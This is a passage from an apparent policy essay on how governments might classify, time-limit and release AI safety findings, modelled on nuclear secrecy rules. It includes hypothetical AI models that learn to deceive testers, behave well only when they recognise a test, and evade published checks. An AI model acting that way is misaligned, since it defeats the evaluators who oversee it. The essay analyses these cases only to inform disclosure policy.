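| Fusion research | Kurchatov's lecture | 28 months | 7 |
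| Default release date | Classification | 10 years | 30 |
| Automatic release | The record's creation | 25 years | 75 |

The fast releases look faster than they were because of the dates they are measured from. Some of the physics in Smyth's account was already years old, and American fusion research had been secret for seven years. Although AI shouldn't be expected to keep doubling at this rate for a decade, even METR's slowest rate would mean almost two doublings in a year. A 25-year rule would therefore release information too late to help developers, though historians could still use it.

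Some findings stay useful longer than the models they came from. A discovery about how a common training method produces deception could matter after three doublings if developers were still using the method. Releasing it late would be better than never releasing it, but developers would have spent those years repeating the fault.

### Deciding before anyone stamps the report

Keeping most safety findings unclassified from the start would be quicker than declassifying them later. An agency could do this through its classification guides, using the Energy Department's nuclear rules as a model. According to the eCFR, officials presume that basic science, magnetic fusion technology and most information about civilian power reactors are unclassified. The presumption also covers the fact that a weapon uses safety features such as fire-resistant parts, but not necessarily how those parts work.

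An AI guide could likewise presume that a fault's existence, its symptoms, tests that detect it and ways to repair it are unclassified. It could list working recipes for evading safety tests as Secret. An official who wanted to classify a warning would then have to justify an exception, which would partly correct the incentive to classify when in doubt. The nuclear presumptions also allow exceptions, since they hold "as a rule, but not necessarily in every case" (regulation text from CustomsMobile).

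Much would depend on how well agencies wrote the guides. In fiscal year 2024, ISOO examined nine guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and DARPA, and found faults in eight. Two did not give a classification level for each item. Three gave no specific reasons or left too much to the reader's judgement. Nine guides are a small sample, but a vague exemption for "safety" would probably leave a nervous employee still unsure what she could share.

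The government could also limit secrecy to a few narrow subjects and protect those strongly, much as the Moynihan Commission wanted. For AI, these might include evasion recipes, direct tests of weapons knowledge and training methods that give a large advantage. This would leave most safety research open, but it would concentrate secrecy on the methods where a hidden fault could do the most damage. Those subjects would therefore need reviewers who could see all the relevant compartments.

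Short expiry dates need no new law, because an official may already choose a date less than ten years away. A classification guide could make six months the default and require an outside reviewer to approve any extension. But because a new document takes on the longest secrecy period among its sources, a finding classified for six months could end up in a report classified for 25 years. The agency would need to keep the finding in a separate document and publish it when the period ended, since expiry alone does not publish it.

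Writing an unclassified version alongside each secret report would avoid much of the wait. Obama told agencies to put small amounts of secret material in a separate addendum, or to prepare a version for wider release, "whenever practicable". A busy author can easily decide that it isn't. A firm requirement, with a deadline and a named person responsible, would come closer to what Groves did when he commissioned Smyth before the war ended.

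### When the warning gives away the method

These rules work well if the laboratory can describe the deception without describing its secret training method. But suppose the method rewards a model in an unusual way that makes it much better at long tasks and also teaches it to deceive testers. Then anyone who learns exactly what causes the deception also learns how to build a stronger model.

| Rule | If the safety finding can stand alone | If it reveals the secret method |
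|---|---|---|
| Safety findings unclassified by default | Staff can publish it at once | The exemption conflicts with the entry protecting the method |
| Narrow secret areas | It falls outside them | It falls inside one, under the strictest protection |
| Six-month expiry | The delay is short but unnecessary | The warning and the method come out together |
| Unclassified version | It can give the warning and the remedy | It can give the symptoms, but not the cause |

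The exemption would probably be overridden unless the guide gave it priority over the conflicting entry, because staff must carry over the markings on the method. Nuclear rules have had a similar gap. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification prohibitions* (2014) forbade officials to use secrecy to delay the release of information "bearing solely on" the environment or public or worker health and safety. That prohibition would not cover a safety finding that also revealed a valuable method.

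An unclassified version could still be useful. The laboratory might warn that some models behave well only when they recognize a test, and publish a way to check for this. Other developers could then examine their own models, but they would not know what to change if they found the fault, and outsiders could not verify its cause. The published test could also stop working if later models learned to recognize it.

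Warning a developer that already uses the method would reveal only that the method is faulty. But it is hard to find out who uses it without describing it to everyone. A small body with security clearance could ask each frontier developer to describe its training in confidence, compare the descriptions with the secret finding, and warn those whose methods matched. This would protect the companies most at risk, but they would have to trust the body with their most valuable secrets. It would do little for university researchers who might have found a better explanation.

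An official would still have to decide whether to release the method itself. A good place to start is the test that Groves's advisers used in 1945, which was whether a small group of competent scientists could discover it within a year. If they could, secrecy would give the government a lead of perhaps three doublings, and every developer that found the method independently during that time would also get the fault. If they couldn't, the lead might be worth more, and the official would have to weigh it against the harm that a deceptive model could do before the classification expired.
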